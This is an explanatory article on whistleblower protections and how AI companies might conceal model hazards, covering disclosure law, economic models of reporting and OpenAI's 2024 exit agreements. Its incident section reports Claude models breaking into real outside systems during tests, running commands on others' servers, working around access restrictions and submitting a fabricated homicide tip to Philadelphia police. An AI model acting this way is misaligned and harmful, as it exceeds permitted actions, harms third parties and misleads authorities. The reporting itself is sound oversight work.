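# Whistleblower protections and the concealment of AI risks

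## AI hazards known inside companies and the law on reporting them

Whistleblower protections are legal rules that forbid punishing a person for reporting specified information to specified recipients. They matter in the AI industry because the engineers, researchers, security staff and contractors who build and test large models often learn of a danger before regulators, customers or journalists can. Their employer may prefer to keep the danger quiet to meet a release date or avoid a lawsuit.

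No broad legal requirement in the United States makes AI developers disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, as Merken and Scarcella explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026). Existing duties apply only in particular circumstances. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people of certain leaks of personal data, and the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, can pursue a company that misrepresents how safe its product is. California's SB 53 requires the largest-scale developers to report a few listed kinds of critical safety incident to the state. A company that sees something alarming in a test, with no leak, no effect on investors and no injured customer, may have no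 duty to report it, in which case outsiders will probably learn of it only if the company or an employee chooses to disclose it.

### Why the developer knows first

A developer runs a model for months before anyone else can, and also runs versions that customers never receive. For example, developers normally run cybersecurity tests with the released model's safeguards switched off, to find out the most harmful things the model can do. The developer's staff also use models on internal projects. The developer keeps the logs, while each customer sees only their own sessions.

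*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, concluded that the leading laboratories have the fullest information about their models' capabilities and risks. Outsiders learn mostly what developers choose to tell them. The report cites a 2024 transparency index on which major developers averaged 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about their efforts to reduce them.

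An AI company's logs can hold evidence of serious incidents, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows. It describes four occasions on which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the model connected to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The search missed a batch of transcripts, and staff found the fourth incident, from January 2026, only in August, while gathering material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, which nobody outside the company could have done. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude itself reviewed those, and the company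 found nothing else as severe.

### The false police tip

A month later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, dated October 9, 2026. The report covers milder misbehaviour on real websites, some of them belonging to federal, state and local agencies. In some cases Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on someone else's server. In others it worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token.

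The case that drew the most attention involved a false tip to police. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms. On July 18 the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a tip that described seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. It had been there for almost three months, and the police had no way of telling that an AI had written it.

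The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. According to the timeline in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the company discovered it on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say Anthropic notified them nine days later, on October 7. Anthropic gives the date as October 8 and says it shared the finding as soon as it had finished a technical review.

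### What counts as concealment

Concealment means knowing about a hazard and withholding that information from regulators, users or the public. People often misuse the word for cases that meet only one of these conditions.

A company that never looks for a hazard has no findings to withhold. It may be careless, even disgracefully so, but the most its employees can disclose is that nobody is looking. The first 72 days of the police tip fit this description. The next nine days are harder to classify. Most people wouldn't call a short pause to establish what happened concealment, but there is no fixed grace period, and a technical review becomes a weaker excuse the longer it runs. Deliberate ignorance is also hard to classify. If an executive suspects a danger and cancels the test that would confirm it, it seems too generous to call this a mere failure to look, and criminal courts often treat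 such avoidance as equivalent to knowledge.

Good-faith disagreement about the size of a hazard is not concealment. Anthropic judged that its cases had "minimal real-world impact". The Philadelphia police, who found no sign of a breach of their systems, still regarded a fabricated homicide tip as serious. By then both had the main facts, and they weighed them differently. Disagreement shades into concealment when a company keeps back the facts that would let outsiders form their own view, or denies in public what its own staff have found. Tobacco manufacturers did both: as Bommasani and colleagues recount, the companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while from 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed how uncertain the matter was. (The study expressly declines to attribute the same motives to AI companies.)

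A company may also have reason to withhold details that would help an attacker. Anthropic did not name the organisations whose sites Claude had misused, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. But it notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House, so the people who could repair the flaws heard about them. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which developers publish the general nature of a risk, which they can usually do without harm, but first give the specifics of a vulnerability to whoever can fix it. If a company cites security but tells neither the public nor anyone with the power to act, it is using security as a pretext.

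An outsider reading a company's report can rarely tell which of these situations explains a gap in it. In a statement that Bot Mutiny reproduces, Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight laboratory, welcomed Anthropic's voluntary disclosure but said it underscored the need for independent verification. An employee who has seen the underlying records can sometimes provide that verification.

### What a company's knowledge means in court

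People whom a hazard injures may sue, and what the company knew then affects what it pays.

Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take in the same position. The injured person must show that the company owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused the harm. Judges sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. P depends on what the company knows. Suppose a fix costs $1 million and a failure would cost outsiders $500 million. If the company has good grounds to put the chance of failure at 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $500,000 and leaving out the fix is defensible. If an internal test then puts the chance at 1 in 50, the expected loss rises to $10 million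 and leaving out the fix is negligent. Courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, so the test can count even if no executive read the results. A company is also responsible for what it should have known, but an injured person will find that much harder to prove than knowledge recorded in a memo.

Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm it causes even if it was careful and did not know of the danger. American courts apply the rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, and to products that leave the factory with a defect. The company's knowledge does matter in claims over a missing warning, because most states hold a manufacturer liable only for risks it knew of or could have discovered. It also matters for punitive damages, which a jury can add to compensation when a company knew of a danger and consciously disregarded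 it. Whether a court would apply strict liability to harm from an AI model depends on the state and on whether the court regards the model as a product.

Lawsuits come after the injury. Litigation eventually exposed the tobacco companies' research, and in a 1998 settlement with state governments the companies agreed to payments that Bommasani and colleagues put at $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. By then, more than four decades had passed since the companies began to sow doubt about the harms of smoking. A warning from an employee can come sooner, if the employee can bear the consequences of giving it.

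### Dismissal at will

An employee who warns their company that an AI model is dangerous usually has little job security. In every US state except Montana, employment is at will by default, so either side may end it at any time, for any reason or none, unless a statute or contract prohibits that reason. Statutes prohibit firing someone because of race or sex, for example, but they do not prohibit firing someone for giving such a warning unless a legislature has specifically included it.

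A 1974 Pennsylvania case shows how far the rule can reach. George Geary, who sold steel tubing for U.S. Steel, by his account warned his superiors that a new product was badly tested and dangerous to users. They told him to follow directions, and he took the matter to a vice-president. The company re-examined the tubing and withdrew it from the market, but it also dismissed Geary, and the state's supreme court held that he had no claim. Many state courts have since allowed suits over dismissals that violate a clear public policy. However, they usually look for that policy in existing law, so these suits offer little protection to someone who warns of a danger that no law yet addresses. Resigning before speaking out does not solve the problem either, because a contract can still bind a former employee, as OpenAI's exit agreements did until 2024.

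### The five questions in every whistleblower law

A whistleblower statute bars employers from dismissing someone for making a protected report, but not for other reasons. The strength of that protection depends on five questions, including who is covered, what they can report, to whom they can report it, and how the law is enforced. Bommasani and colleagues consider the first three for AI developers, using the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers federal employees, as their model. They deliberately leave enforcement aside.

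1. Who is protected? Most such laws for the private sector cover all of an organisation's employees. Contractors are the doubtful case. Including them brings in more people who may have seen something, at the price of extra reporting channels that the developer has to build.
2. For reporting what? Many existing laws centre on violations of law, which suits AI poorly. A developer that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may be running an obvious risk and breaking no law at all.
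3. To whom? The recipient might be a manager, the board, a government agency, a legislator or a newspaper, and a statute can protect a report to one of them while leaving the same words to another unprotected. Legislators have some reason to be selective, since a report may contain trade secrets or information that someone could misuse.
4. Against what treatment? Retaliation includes dismissal and demotion, but also threats and the loss of pay or equity. A ban on dismissal alone would leave an employer free to cancel a stock grant.
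5. With what remedy? A court might order the employer to give the job back, to pay lost wages or to compensate for other harm. A law might instead provide only for a fine, which goes to the state and leaves the employee out of work.

A whistleblower can lose protection by failing a single legal condition, even if they meet the others. For example, a statute that covers only employees does not protect a contractor who accurately reports a serious hazard to the right agency.

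An employee who reports a hazard may be wrong, because hazard reports are partly predictions and someone on one team rarely sees all the evidence. Most whistleblower laws therefore protect a reasonable belief: the employee must actually believe the report, and a reasonable person with the same training and information could have believed it too. Suppose an engineer finds logs in which a model under test appears to be copying patient records from a hospital's server. She reports this to a regulator, but the server turns out to be a replica full of invented patients, which another team had built for the test. The law still protects her if nothing in the logs or in what she had been told showed that the server was a replica. If the other team had written to her about the replica the day before, and she had no reason to doubt them, her belief would not be reasonable, even if it was sincere.

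## How the chance of a report changes a company's decision to conceal

A company that finds a hazard in its product can fix and disclose it, or say nothing and hope that no harm follows. A simple model of a company that cares only about money shows how the chance of a report changes that choice. Many executives care about more than money, but the law is needed most for those who don't.

### The company's costs

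Fixing and disclosing the hazard costs the company C, which includes engineering work, a delayed release and lost customers. The fix removes the risk.

If the company conceals the hazard, an insider reports it with probability r. The company must then pay C to fix the hazard and a sanction of S. With probability 1 − r, nobody reports the hazard and the company faces an expected liability of aL. Here L is the damages it would owe, including any punitive damages, and a is the chance that the hazard causes harm for which victims can make the company pay.

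Concealment is the cheaper choice as long as

C > r(C + S) + (1 − r)aL.

Solving for r gives the reporting probability at which the company stops concealing:

r* = (C − aL) / (C − aL + S).

The term C − aL, the cost of the fix minus expected liability, is what the company saves if it conceals the hazard and nobody reports it. If expected liability exceeds the cost of the fix, concealment saves nothing, and the company fixes the hazard even without a whistleblower.

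In an invented example, a fix costs $100 million, the damages would be $1 billion, and a is 5%, so expected liability is $50 million. If nobody reports, the company conceals and saves $50 million. With a sanction of $50 million, it stops concealing once the reporting probability passes 50%. With a sanction of $1 million, the maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53, it stops only once that probability passes about 98%.

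The chance a is so low because the company pays only if the hazard causes harm, victims trace the harm to the company, and they can prove that it was careless. Suppose the hazard has a 20% chance of causing the $1 billion of harm, victims trace the harm to the company half the time, and they can prove carelessness in half of those cases. Then a is 20% × 50% × 50% = 5%. The public's expected loss is $200 million, twice the cost of the fix, but the company expects to pay only a quarter of that loss. A company too small to pay $1 billion expects to lose even less, because bankruptcy caps L.

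A report can reduce harm even when the threat of one doesn't deter concealment. With a 90% chance of a report and a $1 million sanction, the company in the example still conceals the hazard, because being caught costs it barely more than disclosing. But insiders expose nine out of ten such hazards, and the company then has to fix them. This helps only if the report arrives before the harm. Deterrence is safer because the company acts as soon as it knows about the hazard, but it requires a sanction large enough to change the company's decision.

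### From one insider to twenty

Usually several people know about a hazard, and one report is enough. If 20 insiders each report independently with probability q, the chance that at least one does so is

r = 1 − (1 − q)^20.

Each person then needs only a small willingness to report. q must reach about 3.4% with the $50 million sanction and 17.8% with the $1 million sanction. The table also covers two other sanctions and a smaller group.

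| Sanction | Reporting probability needed | Needed from each of 20 insiders | Needed from each of 5 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 98% | 17.8% | 54.4% |
| $10 million | 83% | 8.6% | 30.1% |
| $50 million | 50% | 3.4% | 12.9% |
| $200 million | 20% | 1.1% | 4.4% |

These figures are probably too optimistic, because insiders at one company do not decide independently. They signed the same contracts, hold the same kind of stock and saw what happened to the last person who complained. Suppose that at half of all companies the staff are too frightened to report anything, while at the other half each insider reports with probability 6.8%. The average is still 3.4%, but the chance of at least one report falls from 50% to 38%. Even if every insider in the second group were certain to report, that chance would be only 50%.

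Insiders also wait for each other to report, a problem game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose every insider wants the hazard reported, and the personal harm from reporting is half as large as the benefit each insider gets from a report. If they all reason alike, each reports with a probability that leaves the others indifferent between reporting and waiting. The chance that at least one reports is then 75% with two insiders but only 52% with twenty, so extra witnesses make a report less likely. Once one insider has reported, however, colleagues may be more willing to confirm the report.

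### The employee's choice

An employee who considers reporting faces a chance t of retaliation, which would cost her D in lost pay, equity and prospects. She can expect to recover M of that loss through the courts. Against this she sets G, the amount she would give up to have a clear conscience, and W, any reward she expects. She reports if

t(D − M) < G + W.

Suppose an engineer would lose $2 million, mostly in unvested stock, if her company retaliated against her for reporting, and she puts the chance of that at 50%. She would give up as much as $300,000 to follow her conscience, and there is no reward for reporting. Without legal protection, her expected loss is $1 million, so she stays silent.

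Now suppose a legislature bans retaliation. The company becomes warier, and t falls to 25%. If it retaliates anyway, she has an even chance of recovering everything, so M falls to $1 million. Her expected loss is now $250,000, and she reports. Either change alone would have left her with an expected loss of $500,000, too much for her to report.

Legal protection therefore mainly changes t and M. A $10,000 penalty for retaliation hardly changes either when the loss is $2 million. An anonymous channel lowers t, restrictions on what a company may put in its contracts can lower D, and a reward programme raises W. On the company's side of the model, all of these measures raise q, which raises r. They do not change the sanction for concealment, so a law that protects reporters well but punishes concealment lightly will expose more concealed hazards than it deters companies from concealing.

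Conscience may be the strongest influence on whether many people report wrongdoing. James Dungan, Liane Young and Adam Waytz analysed a survey of more than 42,000 US government employees, and moral concerns predicted whistleblowing better than fear of reprisal did, according to Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality*. But fear could easily matter more at an AI company, because federal employees have had statutory protection for decades and few of them hold millions of dollars in unvested stock.

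An employee's motive for reporting matters for policy as well as for prediction. Heyes and Kapur (2009), in *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy*, assumed that employees receive no reward and report for one of three reasons: to clear their conscience, to do what is best for society, or to impose a cost on the employer. For each motive, they worked out how readily a regulator should act on tips and how severely it should punish the offenders it catches. They found that the best policy differs with the motive but generally involves neither imposing the highest possible penalty nor pursuing every complaint, even if doing the latter costs nothing.

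That result is possible because r may depend on S. If r were fixed, a larger sanction would always deter more. But an engineer who wants the best outcome for everyone may hesitate to make a report that would bankrupt her employer and put hundreds of colleagues out of work, while one who wants revenge would be more eager to make it. If the sanction in the example rises from $50 million to $450 million, a 10% chance of a report is enough to stop the company from concealing. But if the prospect of ruin also cuts each of the 20 insiders' chance of reporting from 3.4% to 0.5%, the chance that anyone reports drops to 9.5%, and the company continues to conceal.

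### Rewards and false reports

A reward can compensate a whistleblower for losses that the courts will not repair. *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2016) models an employer who decides whether to break the law and an employee who decides whether to report it for a reward. Reporting brings the employee some personal loss. The employee can also report a violation that never happened, with some chance of success.

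The best reward first rises with what a person stands to lose by reporting, since it takes more money to make people come forward. Once that loss is very large, the best reward drops to zero, because society does better to tolerate the violation than to have someone suffer so much to expose it. The risk of false reports has a similar effect. If an honest employer may face accusations anyway, it gains less by staying honest. A larger reward restores that gain because it draws out more true reports than false ones, until the risk becomes so great that the necessary reward would mostly produce false reports. When the risk of a false report is small, Givati finds that rewards are better than investigators, because an investigator uses up real resources while a reward only moves money from one person to another.

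The conclusion about whistleblowers who suffer heavily for reporting applies poorly to catastrophic hazards. Letting a violation go makes sense if it does less harm than the whistleblower would suffer, but that is hard to argue when the violation might kill dozens of people.

Givati then asked a more practical question in *Of Snitches and Riches* (2017): what is the smallest reward that deters a violation? It grows with the whistleblower's personal cost, so a young employee at a start-up may need more than a car worker close to retirement. It grows with the chance that a true report will fail, perhaps because the agency is overloaded. It also grows with the ratio of the violator's gain to the sanction. This ratio appears in the concealment model too, where the company stops concealing once

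r / (1 − r) = (C − aL) / S.

The ratio on the right is 1 when the sanction is $50 million and 50 when it is $1 million, so the smaller sanction calls for a much larger reward. But American reward programmes usually pay a share of the money collected, which makes the reward smaller when the sanction is smaller. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock markets, pays 10% to 30%. Ten per cent of $50 million is $5 million. Thirty per cent of $1 million is only $300,000, and the unprotected engineer needs an expected reward above $700,000 to report.

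Percentage rewards can also encourage delay. In *Whistle Blowing*, Depoorter and De Mot (2004) studied the False Claims Act, which pays people who expose fraud against the federal government. An insider who receives a share of the sum recovered can gain by letting the fraud grow. Fear that a colleague will report first shortens the wait but only partly solves the problem. The state may later recover money lost to fraud during the delay, but a physical hazard may cause harm before anyone reports it.

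Sanctions can discourage false reports without a cut in the reward. In *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, Spagnolo, Buccirossi and Immordino conclude that severe retaliation calls for larger rewards and tougher sanctions for fraudulent reports, and that such a scheme needs courts accurate enough to tell fraudulent reports from truthful ones. The sanctions must apply only to lies, since punishing honest mistakes would undo the protection for people who report with a reasonable belief. Unfounded reports can do damage even without a reward. In a laboratory experiment by Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018), protection increased reporting, but unfounded claims made prosecutors less willing to investigate.

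### Threats against the only witness

A company can threaten retaliation before anyone reports, as well as retaliate afterward. If the threat works, the company never has to carry it out, so it loses nothing by making it.

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) analysed such threats in a game between a principal (such as a regulator), an agent who may misbehave, and a monitor who sees what the agent does. The regulator cannot verify the monitor's messages. The agent does not see the messages, but it sees whether the regulator intervenes and can credibly threaten to punish the monitor for any intervention.

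Suppose the regulator inspects a company after every report and at no other time. Any inspection is then proof that someone made a report. If only one engineer knows about the hazard, the company can threaten to fire her as soon as an inspector arrives. She stays silent, no inspector comes, and the regulator takes the lack of reports as a sign that nothing is wrong.

The remedy is for the regulator to respond less predictably. Suppose a company threatens to dismiss an engineer if the regulator inspects, and the regulator inspects after 80% of reports and in 20% of cases without one. The threat is then weaker, because a report raises the engineer's chance of dismissal by 60 percentage points, rather than the 100 it would if the regulator inspected after every report and never otherwise. It is also harder to carry out, because in one out of five cases where the engineer stays silent, the company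 must either dismiss a loyal employee or let everyone see that the threat was empty. Random inspections are easier to accept than ignoring a fifth of reports, since a report may concern something that could kill people.

The result depends on the regulator being able to commit to such a policy and being unable to check the reports. An engineer who brings test logs is in a stronger position because the regulator can act on the logs without trusting her, though the company may still work out who had access to them.

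The same logic applies to where people make their reports. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which considers how one country could check another's compliance with an AI treaty, proposes that employees visit a building that the inspecting side has physically secured. If every employee goes, a visit doesn't reveal who talked. But some companies in the AI supply chain have around 100,000 employees, so inviting only the most relevant staff is more practical. This would leave out some people who know something, and the company might lie about who the relevant staff are.

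### Reports under negligence and strict liability

Many reports come after an accident, too late to prevent the harm but before a lawsuit. The effect of such a report depends on the liability rule.

Under negligence, a report can prove that the company knew of the danger. In the example, victims can prove carelessness half the time. If a former employee produces the memo in which the company's researchers described the hazard, that chance may rise to nearly 100%. That doubles a to 10% and expected liability to $100 million, the cost of the fix. A company that was sure such a witness would come forward after an accident would therefore gain nothing from concealment, even if it expected no report before one.

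Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove carelessness, so a is already 10% without any witness. The insider helps by connecting the harm to the company. This can be hard with AI, for instance when victims know that someone broke into their systems but not whose model did it. If the prospect of a witness raised the chance of tracing the harm from 50% to 80%, a would rise to 16% and expected liability to $160 million.

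A company facing negligence claims has more reason to fear an employee who can prove what it knew. It also has more reason to limit what it learns and records about risks.

### Fewer people, fewer records

A company can most easily reduce the chance of a report by telling fewer people about the risk. If each insider has an independent 3.4% chance of reporting, cutting the group from 20 people to 5 lowers the chance of at least one report from 50% to 16%. The remaining five are also easier to identify and threaten.

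Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng modelled how whistleblower rewards affect a manager's decision to conceal a defect, as the McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes. In their model, a manager who discovers a defect decides whether to tell a worker, who can fix it or report it to a regulator. With moderate rewards, the manager tells the worker, who fixes the defect or occasionally reports it. With very large rewards, the worker becomes too likely to report, so the manager says nothing, and both reports and repairs fall. Zheng points to Theranos, the blood-testing company whose founder, Elizabeth Holmes, controlled information so tightly that employees struggled to see how faulty its devices were. Such secrecy worked there for a while, but Holmes had plenty of other reasons to hide the truth, so the example doesn't show that large rewards cause it.

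Secrecy harms a company because its staff cannot do their jobs well without knowing what is wrong. *Leaks, disclosures and internal communication* (Banerjee, Hu and Kim, 2024) models a manager who can divert company cash and mislead an employee, who may leak what she hears to investors. The manager's pay rises with the share price. When the employee has a stronger incentive to leak, investors learn more and the manager diverts less cash. But the manager also has more reason to describe the company too favorably to staff, so that any leak makes it look better, and the employee then makes worse decisions. Whether the company ends up more or less valuable depends on how much it relies on staff acting on accurate information. In the model, requiring more informative public disclosure avoids this trade-off, because investors rely less on leaks and the manager has less reason to mislead staff.

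AI development probably depends heavily on shared information, because the people who train a model, test it and build its safeguards need one another's findings. A company that hides a hazard from most of them will find the hazard harder to fix. Routine secrecy therefore hampers a company's own work, but the company may still be able to restrict a single embarrassing result to a few people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that incentives to report would probably not overcome a determined effort to compartmentalise work and cultivate loyal staff.

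An employer can also try to avoid reports when hiring. De Mot and Mungan (2024), in *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire*, point out that when whistleblowers can win awards, an employer may prefer a less productive candidate who seems unlikely to report. This would be a particularly bad way to choose a safety team, because being willing to object is part of the job.

A company that writes less down makes an employee's report weaker but doesn't prevent it. An engineer who remembers a conversation is less convincing than one who has a memo, and under a negligence rule, victims without the memo are also less likely to prove what the company knew. Destroying documents to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime, but deciding a matter by phone is usually legal. The company needs some records itself, however. Anthropic could find its models' past break-ins only because it had kept the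 transcripts. A developer is therefore more likely to keep the raw logs and discourage staff from writing frank analyses of them, which leaves an employee with evidence that few outsiders can interpret.

### Paying for silence and fixing early

Concealment saves the company in the example $50 million, which it can share with the people who know. The protected engineer expects to lose $250,000 by reporting and values a clear conscience at $300,000, so a payment of slightly more than $50,000 would persuade her to stay silent. Paying twenty such engineers would cost about $1 million. If protection against retaliation makes reporting only slightly better for employees than silence, the company can buy their silence cheaply.

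A reward for reporting raises the cost of buying silence, because the company has to match it. If each engineer could expect $5 million for reporting, the company would have to pay them about $101 million in total, twice what concealment saves. Givati extends the reward model to let the employer bribe the employee who saw the violation. Bribes are also less reliable than you would expect from the arithmetic alone, because someone who would report out of conscience may find the offer outrageous, and someone who accepts can come back for more. Companies have usually preferred to obtain silence through contracts, which employees sign long before there is anything to report.

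Lawmakers hope that companies will respond by fixing hazards early, while fixes are cheap. To do that, managers have to know about the hazards, which generally requires employees to report inside the company first. Masaki Iwasaki, writing as a fellow at Harvard Law School, modelled how rewards for external reporting affect internal reporting. In the model, internal reports let the company prevent an offence, while external reports let the regulator deter it through sanctions. As the external reward grows, the probability of an internal report rises to a maximum and then falls to zero. The best reward balances prevention by the company against deterrence by the regulator.

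Like Nan and Zheng's result, this is an argument against very large rewards. It is a weak argument against protection from retaliation, because such protection does not pay an employee to bypass her manager and can cover internal reports just as well as external ones.

### Testing less

A company can avoid having anything to report by not testing for hazards. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has the hazard in the example, and that a test would reveal it. If the company never tests, victims will find it harder to prove carelessness and succeed in one in five traced cases instead of one in two. Then a is 2%, and expected liability is $20 million if the hazard exists.

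Before the company decides whether to test, it can therefore compare three expected costs under negligence:

- Not testing costs $2 million, which is 10% of $20 million.
- Testing and concealing a bad result costs $5 million, if nobody reports.
- Testing and fixing the hazard costs $10 million.

The test may also bring a commercial benefit, such as a good result to show customers. If nobody would ever report, the company runs the test when this benefit, minus the cost of the test, exceeds $3 million. If the threat of a report is strong enough to force a fix, the net benefit must exceed $8 million. Whistleblower protection therefore stops the company from testing when the net benefit is between $3 million and $8 million.

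In this example, the public loses nothing when protection leads the company not to test, because without protection the company would have found the hazard and hidden it, leaving it just as dangerous. The public does lose whatever else the test would have revealed. It might have uncovered other faults that were cheap enough for the company to repair without any pressure, or shown that the model was safe, which customers would have liked to know.

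*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) bases its analysis on the second of these benefits. In its model, a firm can pay to learn how much harm its product will cause. Under voluntary disclosure, the firm publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Silence makes buyers suspicious, but not enough to force every firm to disclose, because some silent firms have not tested and buyers cannot tell them apart from firms with bad results.

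Write π(h) for the firm's profit when buyers expect harm h. Under mandatory disclosure, information is worth

E[π(h)] − π(E[h])

to the firm: its average profit when buyers know the true harm, less its profit when everyone assumes the average. Under voluntary disclosure the firm gains the extra profit from good news and loses nothing from bad news, because it can hide bad news. Information is therefore always worth more to it, and more firms test.

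For example, suppose that a product is equally likely to be harmless or very harmful. With a straight-line demand curve, the firm might earn $25 million if buyers know the product is harmless, $1 million if they know it is harmful, and $9 million if they assume the average. Under mandatory disclosure, a test is worth $4 million to the firm because it raises expected profit from $9 million to $13 million. Now suppose that disclosure is voluntary and half of all such firms test. Buyers expect more harm from a silent firm's product, so a silent firm earns only about $5.4 million. A test gives the firm an even chance of earning $25 million instead, so it is worth about $9.8 million. If the test costs $6 million, the firm buys it only under voluntary disclosure. But the information is worth $8 million to society if buyers receive it, so under mandatory disclosure the firm skips a test that it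 ought to run.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better, because mandatory disclosure gives buyers the bad news that firms already have, while voluntary disclosure leads to more tests and so more good news. Their result is the same under negligence, because they assume that courts set the standard of care correctly and that firms always meet it, so firms never pay damages. Under strict liability the two rules are equivalent, because buyers know they will be compensated for any harm, so a product's risk does not affect what they will pay for it.

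Whistleblower protection moves a company partway from voluntary to mandatory disclosure, since bad news may now come out against its wishes. Polinsky and Shavell had to assume that the state can sometimes find out whether a firm has information it denies having, and whistleblower protection helps make that assumption true.

Two other assumptions in the economic model limit how far its result applies to AI. First, it assumes that the people harmed are customers, who can refuse to buy. When someone uses an AI model to attack a hospital, the victims may never have dealt with the developer, and disclosure may have little effect on its sales. Second, it assumes that firms choose how carefully to make the product before they learn how harmful it is, so they cannot fix it after a bad result. Fixing problems before release is one of the main reasons for an AI developer to test, and including this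 in the economic model would strengthen the case for forcing disclosure of bad results.

Legal requirements can keep a company testing. Polinsky and Shavell note that if the government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, mandatory disclosure would be clearly desirable, because it could not discourage testing. Real testing rules are narrower. American law requires bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test resistance to a particular flame for 30 minutes but not the toxicity of the smoke. Regulators can require only the tests they know to ask for, and the developer of a new kind of AI model often knows better than they do which tests matter.

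Liability can fill part of the gap by making it expensive not to test. Under strict liability, the untested model in the example has an expected cost of $10 million, the same as the cost of testing and fixing it, so any commercial benefit is enough to justify the test. A negligence rule has a similar effect if courts readily find that a company should have known about the hazard. Victims then need evidence that the company skipped an obvious test, and the best witness may be the employee who proposed it. If a whistleblower law protects her for reporting a missing test as well as a bad result, skipping tests becomes a much less reliable way to conceal a hazard.

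## Confidentiality and nondisparagement agreements

Companies use two main kinds of contract to keep employees silent. A confidentiality agreement, often called an NDA, forbids disclosing the company's non-public information. A nondisparagement agreement forbids criticising the company, even if the criticism is based on public information.

### What each agreement forbids

Suppose a researcher has left an AI company where, in an unpublished test, a model gave a novice workable plans for attacking a water system. If she describes the test to a journalist, she breaks her confidentiality agreement, even if she praises the company's response. A nondisparagement agreement alone would not stop her from giving that favorable account. If she instead keeps quiet about the test but writes an article calling the company's published safety report careless, she breaks a nondisparagement agreement but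 not her confidentiality agreement, because she relies only on public information.

Someone who has signed both a confidentiality agreement and a nondisparagement agreement can safely say little about the company beyond praise for what it has already published. Confidentiality agreements are the bigger obstacle to exposing a concealed hazard, because the key facts are not public. Nondisparagement agreements mostly deprive the public of informed opinion, and they can mislead people who take an expert's silence for approval. In a 2024 discussion that simeon_c started on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, one participant had signed at least three confidentiality agreements with OpenAI and thought this reasonable. But they argued that anyone under a secret nondisparagement agreement should probably not hold a job in which their silence about a company might look like a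 good sign.

### Pay that depends on a signature

Employees normally sign a confidentiality agreement when they join, but a nondisparagement clause often appears only in the exit agreement they are offered when they leave. The company usually offers severance pay in return for the employee giving up the right to sue and sometimes the right to criticise. An employee who refuses then loses the severance but keeps everything she has already earned.

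The bargain is much harsher if the employee could lose pay they have already earned. AI start-ups pay their staff largely in equity that vests, or becomes the employee's own, in stages over several years. Under a clawback clause, the company can cancel even vested equity if a former employee refuses to sign the exit agreement or later breaks it.

Control over share sales can have nearly the same effect. A private company's shares do not trade on a stock market, so its employees usually wait for a tender offer, when the company lets them sell. In *'I'm just stuck'*, Roytburg (2026) interviewed Andrew Ho, a researcher who had just left OpenAI with about $700,000 in shares that he could not legally sell until some time after the company's stock-market listing. Ho still felt free to say publicly that the leading AI companies were overvalued. But a company that chooses who may sell can prevent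 a critic from selling for years.

An exit agreement can also forbid the signer to reveal that it exists. Colleagues who are about to leave cannot find out what others signed or whether anyone negotiated better terms, and reporters cannot tell whether a former employee is content with the company or barred from criticizing it. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that nobody can check what such an agreement covers, and that people who are unsure of their obligations tend to share almost nothing about the company.

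### OpenAI's exit terms in 2024

OpenAI used all of these devices. The case became public because of Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast AI progress in the company's governance division. He resigned in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. According to a New York Times report republished by the NZ Herald, he refused to sign the standard exit papers and was prepared to forfeit vested equity worth about $1.7 million. On LessWrong he put the equity at 85% or more of his family's net worth. He wanted to be able to criticise the company later, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say. The confidentiality terms he had signed on joining still bound him.

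In the model of the employee's choice, the engineer would give up $300,000 for a clear conscience. Kokotajlo was ready to give up more than five times that amount rather than sign OpenAI's nondisparagement agreement, but most people who left the company signed it.

On May 17, 2024, the news site Vox described the agreement. In the passage that the programmer and blogger Willison quotes, the ban on criticising OpenAI lasted for the rest of the signer's life, and even acknowledging the agreement broke it. Five days later Vox published company documents that showed how the pressure worked:

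- A separation letter required departing staff to sign a release within 60 days in order to keep their vested equity.
- In two cases the papers expired after only seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing could affect their equity.
- One former employee refused to sign and sought a lawyer. The company's later papers dropped the threat to cancel his equity and told him instead that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed.
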